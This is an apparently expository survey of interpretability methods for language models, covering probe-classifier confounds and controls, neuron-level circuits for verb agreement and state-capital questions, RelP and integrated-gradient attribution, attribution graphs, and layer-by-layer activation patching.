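A classifier can look successful because the researcher reads the activations after the model has answered. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) asked a 28-layer vision-language model whether photographs showed happiness, sadness, fear or a neutral scene, then trained a classifier at each layer to predict the photograph's label.

When the classifier used activations at the first token of the answer, its balanced accuracy (the average over the four classes) was already 0.661 at layer 0, where the vector is little more than the embedding of that token. The model's own balanced accuracy was 0.657, so the classifier was probably just identifying the model's answer from the token. At the last token of the prompt, which is the same for every photograph, accuracy was exactly chance (0.250) at layer 0 and rose to 0.714 at layer 22.

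The hallucination study may have a similar problem. Read literally, its formulas use activations at the positions of the answer tokens, which the model computes after it has output each token and received it back as input. These activations can influence later answer tokens, but they can't have caused the first one. If wrong answers more often contain common names, for example, the classifier might select neurons that respond to common names. Reading the activations one token earlier would avoid this problem. The GRU study did the equivalent by looking for triggering neurons in the state just before the assigned token.

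### Controls for a classifier-based selection

Besides reading the activations before the answer and checking that accuracy at layer 0 is at chance, researchers need several other controls:

- **Random labels.** *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks that assign random labels to words. A classifier that does well on these is memorising words. Zhou also shuffled the labels and repeated the whole selection procedure, to see what it would find when there was nothing to find.
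- **Resampled data.** When Cavus and colleagues refitted their classifier on resampled data, the average overlap between two lists (shared neurons divided by all neurons on either list) was only 0.45 to 0.69. Of their 22 selections across three datasets, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) combined L1 and L2 penalties, fitted the classifier on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60% of them.
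- **Difficult negative examples.** Kadir and colleagues' classifiers had perfect held-out AUROC even before the final specificity check on the heads, but they flagged every question about an IP address when the prompt contained no record. After the check, the three Qwen models flagged none of these questions, while the two Gemma models still flagged all of them.
- **Matched interventions.** Zhou zeroed 256 neurons selected for fear, which lowered the share of fearful photographs the model recognised by 12.9 percentage points and hardly affected the other classes. None of 80 control sets had as large an effect. They included random neurons, neurons from the same layers, neurons with similar activation sizes, and sets selected with shuffled labels. Cavus and colleagues propose a harder test that they have not yet run, which is to ablate unselected neurons that correlate strongly with the selected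 ones.
- **The right output.** Zhou's fear neurons were necessary for recognising fear, but zeroing them changed the share of unsafe buildings that the same model identified by only 2.7 points. Adding a fear direction to the residual stream raised that share by 48.6 points. An intervention should therefore measure the output that the researcher wants to explain.

Gradients can rule out some false candidates before any intervention. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the sparse-autoencoder features that matter most to a classifier with those to which the model's output is most sensitive. Ablating features on both lists changed the model's answer much more often than ablating the same number of random features or features that only the classifier used. Ablating the classifier-only features changed the classifier's prediction but not the model's behaviour.

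## Neuron circuits for verb agreement and state capitals

Attribution methods and classifiers produce lists of neurons. A *circuit* describes a behaviour more fully, as a small set of units and the influence each has on later ones. Arora and colleagues traced circuits of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, first for verb agreement and then for questions about state capitals. They count the same neuron at two token positions as two units, so each unit has both a layer and a position. In this section, "late" refers to the layer.

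A typical neuron has several unrelated functions, so most earlier researchers built circuits from features learned by sparse autoencoders or transcoders rather than from single neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons work about as well if one reads them at the right place and ranks them with a suitable method.

### The agreement task

Each prompt stops just before a verb, and the model has to choose the form that agrees with the subject. The benchmark, which comes from earlier research on sparse autoencoders, has four sentence structures:

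| Structure | Prompt | Verb | Changed prompt | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | The parent | is |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | The athlete that the manager | likes |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | The athletes that the managers like | do |
| After a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | The secretary near the cars | has |

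For each structure, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to select neurons and 40 other pairs to test them. They measured the logit difference

$$m = z_y - z_{y'},$$

where $y$ is the correct verb form for the prompt and $y'$ is the form for the changed prompt. For "The parents", $m$ is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". A neuron that raises both forms equally has no effect on $m$, so the circuit covers the choice between singular and plural but not whatever makes the model expect a verb.

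To build a circuit of a given size $k$, they ranked the neurons by attribution and took the top $k$.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Two ablations test a circuit $C$. The first mean-ablates every neuron outside the circuit and measures the logit difference that remains, $m(C)$. The second ablates the circuit and leaves the other neurons alone, which gives $m(\bar C)$. If $m(M)$ is the logit difference of the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value when all the neurons are ablated, then

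$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

with each $m$ averaged over the test prompts. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better.) Suppose the logit difference is 3.0 in the intact model, 0.2 with every neuron ablated, 2.9 with only the circuit working and 0.3 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then 2.7/2.8, or 0.96, and completeness is 0.1/2.8, or 0.04.

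Faithfulness tests whether the circuit is sufficient in the strict sense, and completeness tests whether it is necessary. The two-unit examples from the first section show why both metrics are needed. If either of two neurons can produce the output alone, a circuit containing just one of them has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the other neuron still produces the output. If the output requires both neurons, a circuit containing just one has a perfect completeness of 0, but its faithfulness is also 0.

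These scores describe only the MLP neurons. The researchers do not ablate the attention heads in these runs, so the heads still carry information from the subject to the position before the verb. Whatever the heads contribute without the neurons is part of $m(\varnothing)$, which the formulas subtract. A faithfulness of 1 therefore means that the circuit accounts for everything the MLP neurons add to the choice, not that it could make the choice without attention.

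### Before and after the output matrix

Earlier studies found that circuits made of neurons were much larger than circuits made of learned features, but they defined neurons as the coordinates of the MLP block's output, after the output matrix. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations just before that matrix. When units were ranked with integrated gradients, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller at the same quality, even though Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 times as many of these activations as output coordinates.

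To see how such a large difference can arise, suppose that only one neuron in a layer responds to whether the subject is singular or plural, and that its effect on the logit difference is spread evenly over the 4,096 coordinates of the block's output. The circuit then needs only one unit before the output matrix, but nearly 3,700 coordinates after it to keep 90% of the effect. Each of those coordinates also carries the contributions of thousands of other neurons. Real weights are uneven, so fewer coordinates would be enough, but still far more than one.

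Arora and colleagues attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which acts on each neuron separately but not on each output coordinate. The attribution scores are consistent with this explanation. Neuron scores are more spread out and include more extreme values than output coordinate scores, so a few top-ranked neurons account for more of the effect.

The choice of unit also affects which layers appear to produce the behaviour. The highest-scoring output coordinates are heavily concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring neurons are spread much more evenly through the model. A researcher who looked only at output coordinates might conclude that the model computes verb agreement almost entirely in those two layers.

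The same comparison in Gemma-2-2B again gave circuits about 100 times smaller, and Gemma-2-9B showed a consistent pattern.

### Integrated gradients and RelP

For the first ranking, Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients with ten steps, from a neuron's value on the changed prompt, $v(x')$, to its value on the original, $v(x)$. This takes ten backward passes through the model, and the result is still an approximation.

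The second ranking uses RelP, short for relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted it from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for explaining the decisions of image classifiers and other networks. Arora and colleagues developed the same method independently at about the same time. RelP leaves the model's output on the prompt unchanged but treats parts of the computation as constants when it calculates gradients:

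| Step | Calculation | Treatment in RelP |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | $x_i/\rho$ | hold the scale $\rho$ fixed |
| Swish | $x\,\sigma(x)$ | hold $\sigma(x)$ fixed |
| Attention | $\sum_k A_k v_k$ | hold the attention weights $A_k$ fixed |
| Gated neuron | product of two inputs | halve the gradient |

The score of a neuron is then

$$\mathrm{RelP}(v) = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v},$$

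where $m_{\text{frozen}}$ is the logit difference calculated with these rules.

The Swish rule avoids a problem with ordinary gradients, which can be zero where the function's value is not. Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28 at $x = -1.28$. The gradient there is zero, so multiplying it by $x$ gives no credit. RelP holds $\sigma(x)$ at 0.218 and gives $-1.28 \times 0.218 \approx -0.28$, the function's full value. Integrated gradients from a baseline of zero would give the same answer, but only after adding up gradients along the path.

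The halving rule prevents double counting. If a gated neuron multiplies 3 by 4, the gradient with respect to the first factor is 4, and multiplying that by the factor's value of 3 gives a score of 12. The second factor also scores 12, so the two scores total 24, twice the product. Halving the gradient gives each factor a score of 6. With a baseline of zero, the scores of a layer's inputs then add up to its output, as the scores in integrated gradients do.

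A neuron can influence the output by changing which tokens an attention head attends to or the scale of the final normalisation, but RelP's scores omit both effects because of freezing. RelP should therefore give very low scores to entropy neurons, which act mainly through that scale. This may be an advantage for verb agreement, since such neurons change the model's confidence more than its preference for a verb form, but for other behaviours it could leave out units that matter.

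### How well RelP predicts interventions

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP's predictions with the actual effects of patching on 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Ben and Anna went to the park. Ben gave a ball to", which should end with "Anna". For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, RelP's predictions correlated with the patching effects at 0.956, while those from ordinary gradients correlated at 0.006. RelP also did better than gradients in the other seven models. These scores are for whole MLP outputs, not single neurons, so they show that RelP handles deep networks well but not that it ranks neurons correctly.

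In the agreement task, RelP beat integrated gradients in nearly every setting. With about 200 neurons, both faithfulness and completeness were almost perfect. RelP ranked neurons using gradients through a modified calculation, but these scores came from ablations on the original model, so the result does not depend on the approximation being right.

The advantage did not disappear when the researchers selected neurons using a baseline of zero instead of the changed prompts. This matters in practice because most behaviours don't have matched pairs of sentences.

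RelP's advantage over simpler methods is smaller on a benchmark for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. The benchmark's main score measures how far faithfulness is from 1, averaged over circuits of all sizes, so lower is better. On five tasks with Llama 3.1, RelP and a method that uses a single ordinary gradient both averaged 0.08, while two versions of integrated gradients averaged 0.10 and 0.16.

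Results from integrated gradients vary partly because researchers disagree about how to apply it inside a network. The version that scored 0.10 moves the model's input from the changed prompt to the original, averages the gradient with respect to an internal unit along the way, and multiplies that average by the unit's total change. If a unit affects the output only during the first half of this path but changes from 0 to 1 only during the second half, its changes never affect the output. This version still gives it an average gradient of 0.5 and therefore a score of 0.5. An older version, called conductance, multiplies the gradient at each step by the unit's change in that step and correctly gives 0. According to Arora and colleagues, recent benchmarks do not use conductance.

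### Neurons against sparse-autoencoder features

With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. With RelP, they were about as small as circuits of features from autoencoders trained on MLP outputs. RelP improved the results for those features only slightly and did not improve them for residual-stream features.

If anything, the comparison favored the features. A sparse autoencoder reconstructs a vector imperfectly, and the researchers included the leftover part, called the error term, in the circuit as a single unit when its score was high enough. An error term can contain a lot of information that no feature represents, and it has no interpretation. A circuit of neurons needs no error term because neurons are part of the model itself.

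*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin, 2026) gives another reason to treat neurons as units of analysis. It examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found that many of their features are nearly copies of single neurons. In late layers, these "neuron features" make up more than half of the active features. They reappear when the transcoder is retrained, whereas other features vary more between training runs and correspond less well to what the MLP block computes. Studying transcoder features near the output therefore already largely means studying neurons.

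### Inside the agreement circuit

Arora and colleagues looked more closely at a 500-unit circuit for prompts like "The secretaries near the cars", this time ranking the units by integrated gradients. At "secretaries" and "near", most of the important neurons are in the middle layers and respond to whether a noun is singular or plural. At "cars", the last token before the verb, many are in very late layers and respond to whether the coming verb is singular or plural. Seven of the ten highest-scoring neurons at that position are in the last three of the model's 32 layers.

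Neuron 4,140 in layer 17 (layers are numbered from 0) is active on plural nouns in several languages. It appears in the circuit at both the subject and the preposition that follows. The highest-scoring neuron, number 11,158 in layer 30, is active at the last token. It has a score of 0.516, compared with 0.151 for the highest-scoring neuron at the subject. Its activation is positive on the English pronoun "it" and negative on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Neuron 10,537 in layer 29 is active before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch, but the sign of its activation doesn't correspond neatly to singular and plural across the languages.

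It is plausible that the middle-layer neurons mark the subject as plural, attention carries this information forward, and late neurons use it to make "have" more likely. However, the ablations tested the circuit as a whole, and the roles of individual neurons are inferred from their scores and the texts that activate them. Some of the automatic descriptions are little help. For example, the description of the top neuron begins with occurrences of "it" and "may".

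Tracing the connections between neurons proved harder than finding the neurons. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons, the researchers scored up to 500,000 possible connections and removed the weakest. RelP did best when they blocked gradients through the MLP blocks in between, so that each score measured one neuron's direct effect on another. It then reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, still far too many for a person to follow. The test was also indirect, because the researchers ablated missing neurons rather than missing connections. They dropped a neuron from the circuit only when it had lost all of its incoming or all of its outgoing connections. The result therefore shows that the strongest connections link important neurons, but not that the other connections can be removed without harm.

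### From Dallas to Austin in Claude

Verb agreement takes one step. To study a two-step task, Arora and colleagues used an example from Anthropic, whose model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might infer that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

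Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* with an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the units that contribute to one output on one prompt and how they influence one another. To build one, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) in *Circuit Tracing* first train a *cross-layer transcoder*, a network that imitates the model's MLP blocks with features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output at that layer and every later one. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

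They then freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation scales, much as RelP does, so that active features affect one another linearly. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$, its influence on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t},$$

where $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined strength of all the direct paths between them on this prompt. The influences arriving at $t$ add up to its total input, before the threshold that decides whether it becomes active. Finally, the researchers remove weak features and connections and group the remaining features by hand.

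Many features near the end of such graphs are *"say" features*, which promote a particular token or a group of related tokens. In the Dallas graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate "say a capital" features. The Texas and "say a capital" features both activate "say Austin" features and also raise the logit of "Austin" directly. A weaker path runs directly from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and some memorised association.

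### Testing the graph

Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by inhibiting each group of features, setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but hardly changed Texas. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something that was not a capital.

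A negative multiple removes a feature and also pushes the model in the opposite direction. These experiments therefore show that the features can control the answer, but they don't cleanly test whether the features are necessary for it. The method also holds MLP outputs fixed over a range of layers while it changes a feature, so some effects on other features within that range agree with the graph automatically. Lindsey and colleagues consider changes in the model's actual output the most important evidence.

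Their most convincing experiment replaced one state with another. They found the California features on a matching prompt about Oakland, then inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". General damage to the model might stop it from answering "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it answer with the capital of the inserted state. Similar swaps worked for other places, though places other than US states sometimes required stronger activation.

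The features still give only a partial view of the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLP blocks in an 18-layer test model with their best set of features, the top token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. They excluded easy cases by using only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. For a graph of a single prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference exactly but cannot be interpreted. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes.

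### The same steps in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They attributed the sum of the five highest logits instead of a logit difference, and for each question kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5% of that sum. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared at many token positions in every dataset.

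For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. From these, the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into the same six groups that Anthropic had found:

| Group | Neurons | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 |
| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 |

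They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. Scaling any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For example, suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name capitals of other states.

The agreement with the results from Claude is striking because the model and the type of unit both differ. But the researchers knew which groups they were looking for and chose the 23 neurons by hand. The other 234 neurons also passed the attribution threshold, and the grouping does not show what they do.

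### One neuron for "say a capital"

The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is number 8,079 in layer 23. According to its automatic description, it responds to the word "is" in statements about state capitals. On all 50 questions, Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2, in steps of 0.25, and recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city in the question.

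Multiplying the neuron's activity by some factor between 0 and 2 changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. This presumably happens at the low end of the range, where the neuron gives less support to capitals. The intervention is fairly mild, much closer to normal activity than the values used to make Llama talk about dogs.

This is unusually strong evidence that a single neuron affects the choice between two kinds of answer across many questions. The neuron can't determine which capital the model outputs, because it is the same neuron for Austin and Sacramento. When the model outputs "Texas" instead of "Austin", it has evidently identified the state, which supports the two-step account.

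Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, automated the grouping. They described each neuron by how much each input token contributes to its activation and how much the neuron contributes to each of the top logits, then divided the neurons for the whole dataset into 64 clusters with similar profiles. A language model labelled the clusters. Zeroing the one labelled "capital city first token" had these effects:

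| Correct answer | Probability with most other clusters zeroed | Top answer with the capital cluster zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Austin | about 96% | Texas, 93.4% |
| Sacramento | about 94% | California, 87.1% |
| Atlanta | about 34% | Georgia, 96.5% |

For the first question, the probability of "Austin" fell from 96.5% to at most 0.2%. The logit difference between "Austin" and "Texas" therefore moved by more than 10, from about 4 in favour of "Austin" to at least 6 in favour of "Texas".

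On the Atlanta question, the model initially gives "Georgia" a probability of about 63%. Zeroing a cluster labelled "state name bias" made "Atlanta" the top answer, with 43.6% against 34.0% for "Georgia". The neurons that favour capitals thus counteract others that favour states, and on some questions a modest change can switch the top answer.

In Qwen3-32B, zeroing a broad cluster of neurons for capitals also stopped the model from giving the correct answer, but it did not switch to "Texas". Its most likely next token was a formatting mark (59.8%), followed by "City" and "Dallas". Removing such neurons therefore does not always change the answer from the capital to the state.

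Not every task has a group of neurons this easy to identify and this influential. When the researchers applied the same method to addition in Llama, they found clusters for sums near 42, for even sums and for many other properties. But on the question 18 + 24, neither zeroing nor doubling any one of the clusters they tested changed the top answer. The model appears to combine many approximate clues, so it can lose any one of them and still give the same answer.

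### What activates the late units

The "say Austin" neurons are in the last two layers, where they can affect the logits almost directly. Earlier steps that identify Texas and the request for a capital activate them. Zeroing the cluster labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1% and "Atlanta" to 11.8%, even though the late neurons were not zeroed.

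What activates late neurons is also harder to describe than what they promote. In *ADAG*, a language model described the tokens that drive each of the hand-made groups, and another model used those descriptions to predict the contributions. The correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.94 for the Dallas group and 0.98 for the state group, but only 0.44 for "say Austin". A human expert's description of that group reached 0.67.

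Part of the difficulty is that neurons in later layers depend increasingly on tokens further back in the text, whose information reaches them through attention. The eight preceding tokens account well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. However, the neuron that contributes most to a prediction is more often at the position where the model makes that prediction in later layers than in layer 0, where it is at an earlier token more than half of the time.

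Attribution graphs and RelP both freeze the attention patterns, so they can trace what information a head moved from "Dallas" to the end of the prompt, but not why the head attended to "Dallas". A neuron whose only role is to direct attention there would be missing from the circuit, even if it were necessary.

For the same reason, activating a "say" unit is weak evidence about how the model reached an answer. Activating "say Sacramento" features strongly enough would probably produce "Sacramento" on almost any prompt. Replacing Texas with California is a better test because it changes only the state, and the rest of the model still has to compute the capital.

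## Overwriting the whole hidden state, layer by layer

Building a circuit means ranking hundreds of thousands of neurons and testing the top ones. Whole-state patching is much faster but gives a rougher answer, because it overwrites the entire hidden state at one token position instead of testing individual units. Researchers copy the residual stream at one position in a run on a source prompt into the matching position in a run on a target prompt that calls for a different output. They do this separately after each layer and record the next-token prediction each time.

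The resulting curve shows the depth at which the copied state starts or stops changing the output. "Late" refers to layer depth in most of this section, but the last part also covers lateness in time.

The copy replaces the output of every earlier neuron and attention head at that position but leaves the other positions unchanged. Later layers can still get information about the target prompt from those positions through attention, and may restore the target's original answer.

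### Ambiguous words

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, applied this method to words with two meanings. "The rock band" and "The rubber band" end in the same word, but the likely next words differ. The researchers swapped the state at the ambiguous word between two such sentences and compared the ten most likely next tokens with those of the source sentence. For homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, the average overlap was:

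| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

(The ranges cover the two directions of the swap.)

The researchers kept only sentence pairs whose top predictions overlapped by less than 0.4 before patching, so an overlap of 0.34 after an early-layer copy may reflect almost no effect rather than a third of the full effect. A second measure supports this reading. It divides the patched prediction's distance from the target's original prediction by its distance from the source's, so a value of 1 means it is equally far from both. In GPT-2 Small, the median was at most 0.14 in early layers, 22 to 25 in middle layers and over 800 in late ones.

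Scott and colleagues also measured the angle between the word's two states. The angle was widest in the middle layers and narrowed again in the late layers, where the predictions differed most. They interpret the late-layer patching results as evidence that the remaining differences between the states determine the output.

### Why late copies must work

The remaining differences determine the output, but this follows from the architecture and doesn't require a patching experiment to establish. The unembedding matrix receives only the final state at the position where the model makes its prediction, so copying that state after the last layer reproduces the source's prediction exactly, for any pair of prompts, even in a transformer with random weights.

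Before the first layer, two prompts with the same last token at the same position have the same vector there, so copying it changes nothing. The curve therefore has to rise from no effect to complete success as the layers progress, and only the depth and shape of that rise are findings. This makes the middle-layer overlaps of 0.66 to 0.79 more informative than the 0.97.

The shape is easy to misread. Suppose a five-layer model ends with a logit difference between two answers of 5 on the source prompt and −5 on the target prompt. Suppose also that the layers after the copy add whatever they would have added in the target run anyway. The logit difference after patching is then:

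| State copied after | If every layer contributes 1 | If layer 3 contributes all 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No layer | −5 | −5 |
| Layer 1 | −3 | −5 |
| Layer 2 | −1 | −5 |
| Layer 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Layer 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top answer switches at layer 3 in both cases, although in the first case layer 3 matters no more than any other layer. A study that records only the top answer can therefore show an abrupt switch even when the change inside the model is gradual.

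### Copying between two tasks

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) patched between prompts that call for different kinds of answer. They describe next-token prediction as "guess-then-refine". In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens are among the ten most common in the language, and later layers replace about 80% of these guesses. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options rise to the top ranks by about the middle of the model, and the later layers select among them. They made these observations with the tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a learned correction for each layer.

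As a causal test, they copied the hidden state at the answer position from a run where Pythia-6.9B was judging a text's sentiment as "positive" or "negative" into a run where it was answering an exam question with options A to D. The model still answered with one of the four letters when the state was copied at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was copied at a late layer. The switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranks all the valid options at the top.

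Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model first collects the options and then reasons about them. The late result was inevitable, because copying in a late state also copies the output it produces. The early result shows that the model can still find the right kind of answer by attending to the exam question. It does not show that a middle-layer state contains a list of options but no choice yet.

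One could test that by checking which sentiment word the patched model gives at depths near the switch. The model would often give the wrong word for the source text if the copied state contained only the options, but would give the source's own answer if the state already contained the choice. The published curves don't distinguish between the two words.

### From context to prediction

In *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) compared interventions at the input with interventions at the last token. They tested Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, mainly on calendar arithmetic prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Two months from March is".

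They added a difference between average states to the model's state rather than replacing the whole state. To change March to June in the input, they averaged the states at the input month over all prompts with each month, subtracted the March average from the June average, and added the result to the state at "March". To change the output directly, they grouped prompts by the month the model predicted and added the corresponding difference at the last token. They measured how far each change shifted the logit difference between the old and new answers.

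Changes to the input worked in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token worked in the last third, with a sharp transition between the two. Haim and McNamee measured logits instead of counting top answers, so the sharpness is not the kind of illusion shown in the table above. The same pattern appeared with days of the week and hours on a clock. The exact transition layer depends partly on how it is defined, and they chose the intermediate layer where the two curves are closest.

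### Angle and length

A state vector has a direction and a length, and Haim and McNamee changed them separately. In the angular test, they gave the state the average direction for another answer but kept its original length. In the length test, they kept the direction and rescaled the state to the average length for the other answer.

Changing the direction of the last token's hidden state in the last third of the layers shifted the answer, but changing its length had almost no effect at any layer.

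The null result for length is not very surprising, because all three models end with an RMSNorm, which divides the state by a multiple of its length. Rescaling the state after the last layer therefore cannot change the output. Rescaling it after an earlier layer only changes the relative weight of what later layers add, so doubling the state roughly halves that weight. The rescaling was also probably small, because every prompt ended with the same token, whose states are likely to have similar lengths.

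The result is also compatible with entropy neurons, which affect confidence by increasing the residual stream's norm. They add a vector in a new direction, which also changes the state's angle. If they only scaled up the existing state, the normalisation would undo the change.

Haim and McNamee also compared states from Wikipedia text. In the last third of the layers, tokens whose states pointed in more similar directions tended to have more similar predictions. This is compatible with Scott and colleagues' finding that an ambiguous word's two states become more alike in late layers while their predictions diverge. Scott and colleagues compared average angles across layers, while Haim and McNamee compared pairs of states within a layer. All the angles can shrink with depth while the pairs with the widest angles in each layer still have the most different predictions.

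It is harder to explain why changing the direction of the input month's state had little effect even in early layers. Giving a token the average direction for another month is nearly the same as copying that month's state, and copying does work. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) overwrote the whole state at the input day in similar prompts, and this was effective in Llama up to layer 17.

### What the transition depth locates

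The transition depth shows by which layer the last position has received enough information to settle the answer, even though the rest of the prompt calls for a different one. It doesn't show where the model computed the answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, the answer to the day-of-the-week questions appears at the last token at about layer 18. The paper then uses patching to test whether the model computes the answer there or copies it from another position. The results suggest that the number of days arrives at the last token by layer 15, and that an attention head in layer 18 brings in the starting day.

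Some experiments can distinguish a hidden state that holds the answer from one that holds an earlier step toward it. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a vision-language model has to name the letter inside a given shape in an image. The researchers copied the hidden state at the colon just before the answer from a run on one image (the source) into a run on another (the target). When they copied layers 23 to 29, the model named the target image's letter in the panel where the source's letter had been, in up to 78.6% of cases. From layer 30, it named the source's letter instead. The state therefore contained a location at layer 24 and an answer at layer 30. If the researchers had measured only whether the original answer changed, they would have counted both results as successes.

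Whole-state patching cannot identify individual units because it replaces the contributions of all of them at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching the hidden state after 18 layers replaces the summed output of 258,048 MLP neurons and every attention head in those layers at that position. The resulting change in the model's output could be due to any one of these units, or to no single one.

The important units can even come after the transition. Suppose a neuron in layer 30 is essential for the output and responds to the state at the last position. Copying that state at layer 20 makes the neuron fire as it did in the source run, so the copy succeeds without revealing that the neuron matters.

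In *For What Reason?*, Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026) give an example in which the layer where the answer flips reveals little about which components are responsible. Their prompts come in pairs that differ by one word, such as "He slept well last night, so he was ____ to run" ("able") and the same sentence with "yet" ("unable"). In Llama-3-8B, copying the whole hidden state at the last token from one prompt to the other flipped the answer at about layer 15 of 32 and later. Copying the output of any one MLP block had almost no effect. The flip could come from attention, or from several MLP blocks that each contribute a little.

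Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*. They studied vision-language models that correctly say whether one object is left or right of another, but choose "behind" whenever the question adds it as a third option. Copying the last-token state from the two-option prompt to the three-option one fully restored the right answer when done about 60% of the way through the layers or later. The reverse copy began to spoil correct answers at about 64%. The researchers say this locates a transition, not a circuit. To find components, they had to zero small sets of neurons and residual-stream coordinates in a separate experiment.

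### Patching earlier positions

At an earlier position, the success rate instead falls with depth. Copying the state before the first layer is the same as changing a word in the prompt, so it should succeed if the model uses that word at all. Copying it after the last layer cannot affect the next token, because no later attention block will read it.

*MicroLens* (2026) tests a prompt about Russia whose answer is "Moscow". Overwriting the hidden state at "Russia" with the corresponding state from a matching prompt about Japan changes the answer to "Tokyo" at layers up to 21. From layer 22 on, the answer stays "Moscow" because the information that determines it has already reached later positions.

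When the effect disappears at one position and appears at another, information has probably moved between them. Ma and colleagues tested this in the 24-layer InternVL2-1B. Repairing the state at the added option ("behind") worked up to layer 12, and repairing the last token's state worked from layer 14. They then repaired the option's state at layer 12 but reset the last token's state at layer 14 to its original, faulty value. This removed 63.8% of the benefit, so most of the effect passed through the last token.

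### Rhymes and the end of the line

Rhyming poetry is a good test of whether a model prepares an output well before producing it. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright," and had them write the second. They then patched in hidden states from the same line ending in "fear". The words in each of their five pairs are close in meaning but differ in sound, so a shift in rhyme is unlikely to come from a change of subject.

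They patched either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. The table gives the percentage of second lines that rhymed with the new word when they patched all layers at once:

| Family | Sizes (billions of parameters) | Last word | Newline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 32 | 1, 15, 42, 53, 63, 76 | 7, 2, 7, 2, 7, 1 |
| Gemma 3 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | 37, 78, 90, 85 | 1, 0, 0, 67 |
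| Llama 3 | 1, 3, 8, 70 | 59, 87, 79, 75 | 2, 0, 0, 2 |

Patching the last word worked in every model family, though it had almost no effect in the two smallest Qwen models. This patch is close to changing the word itself, so the result mainly shows that the model uses the first line to choose its rhyme. Patching the newline had a clear effect only in Gemma 3 27B.

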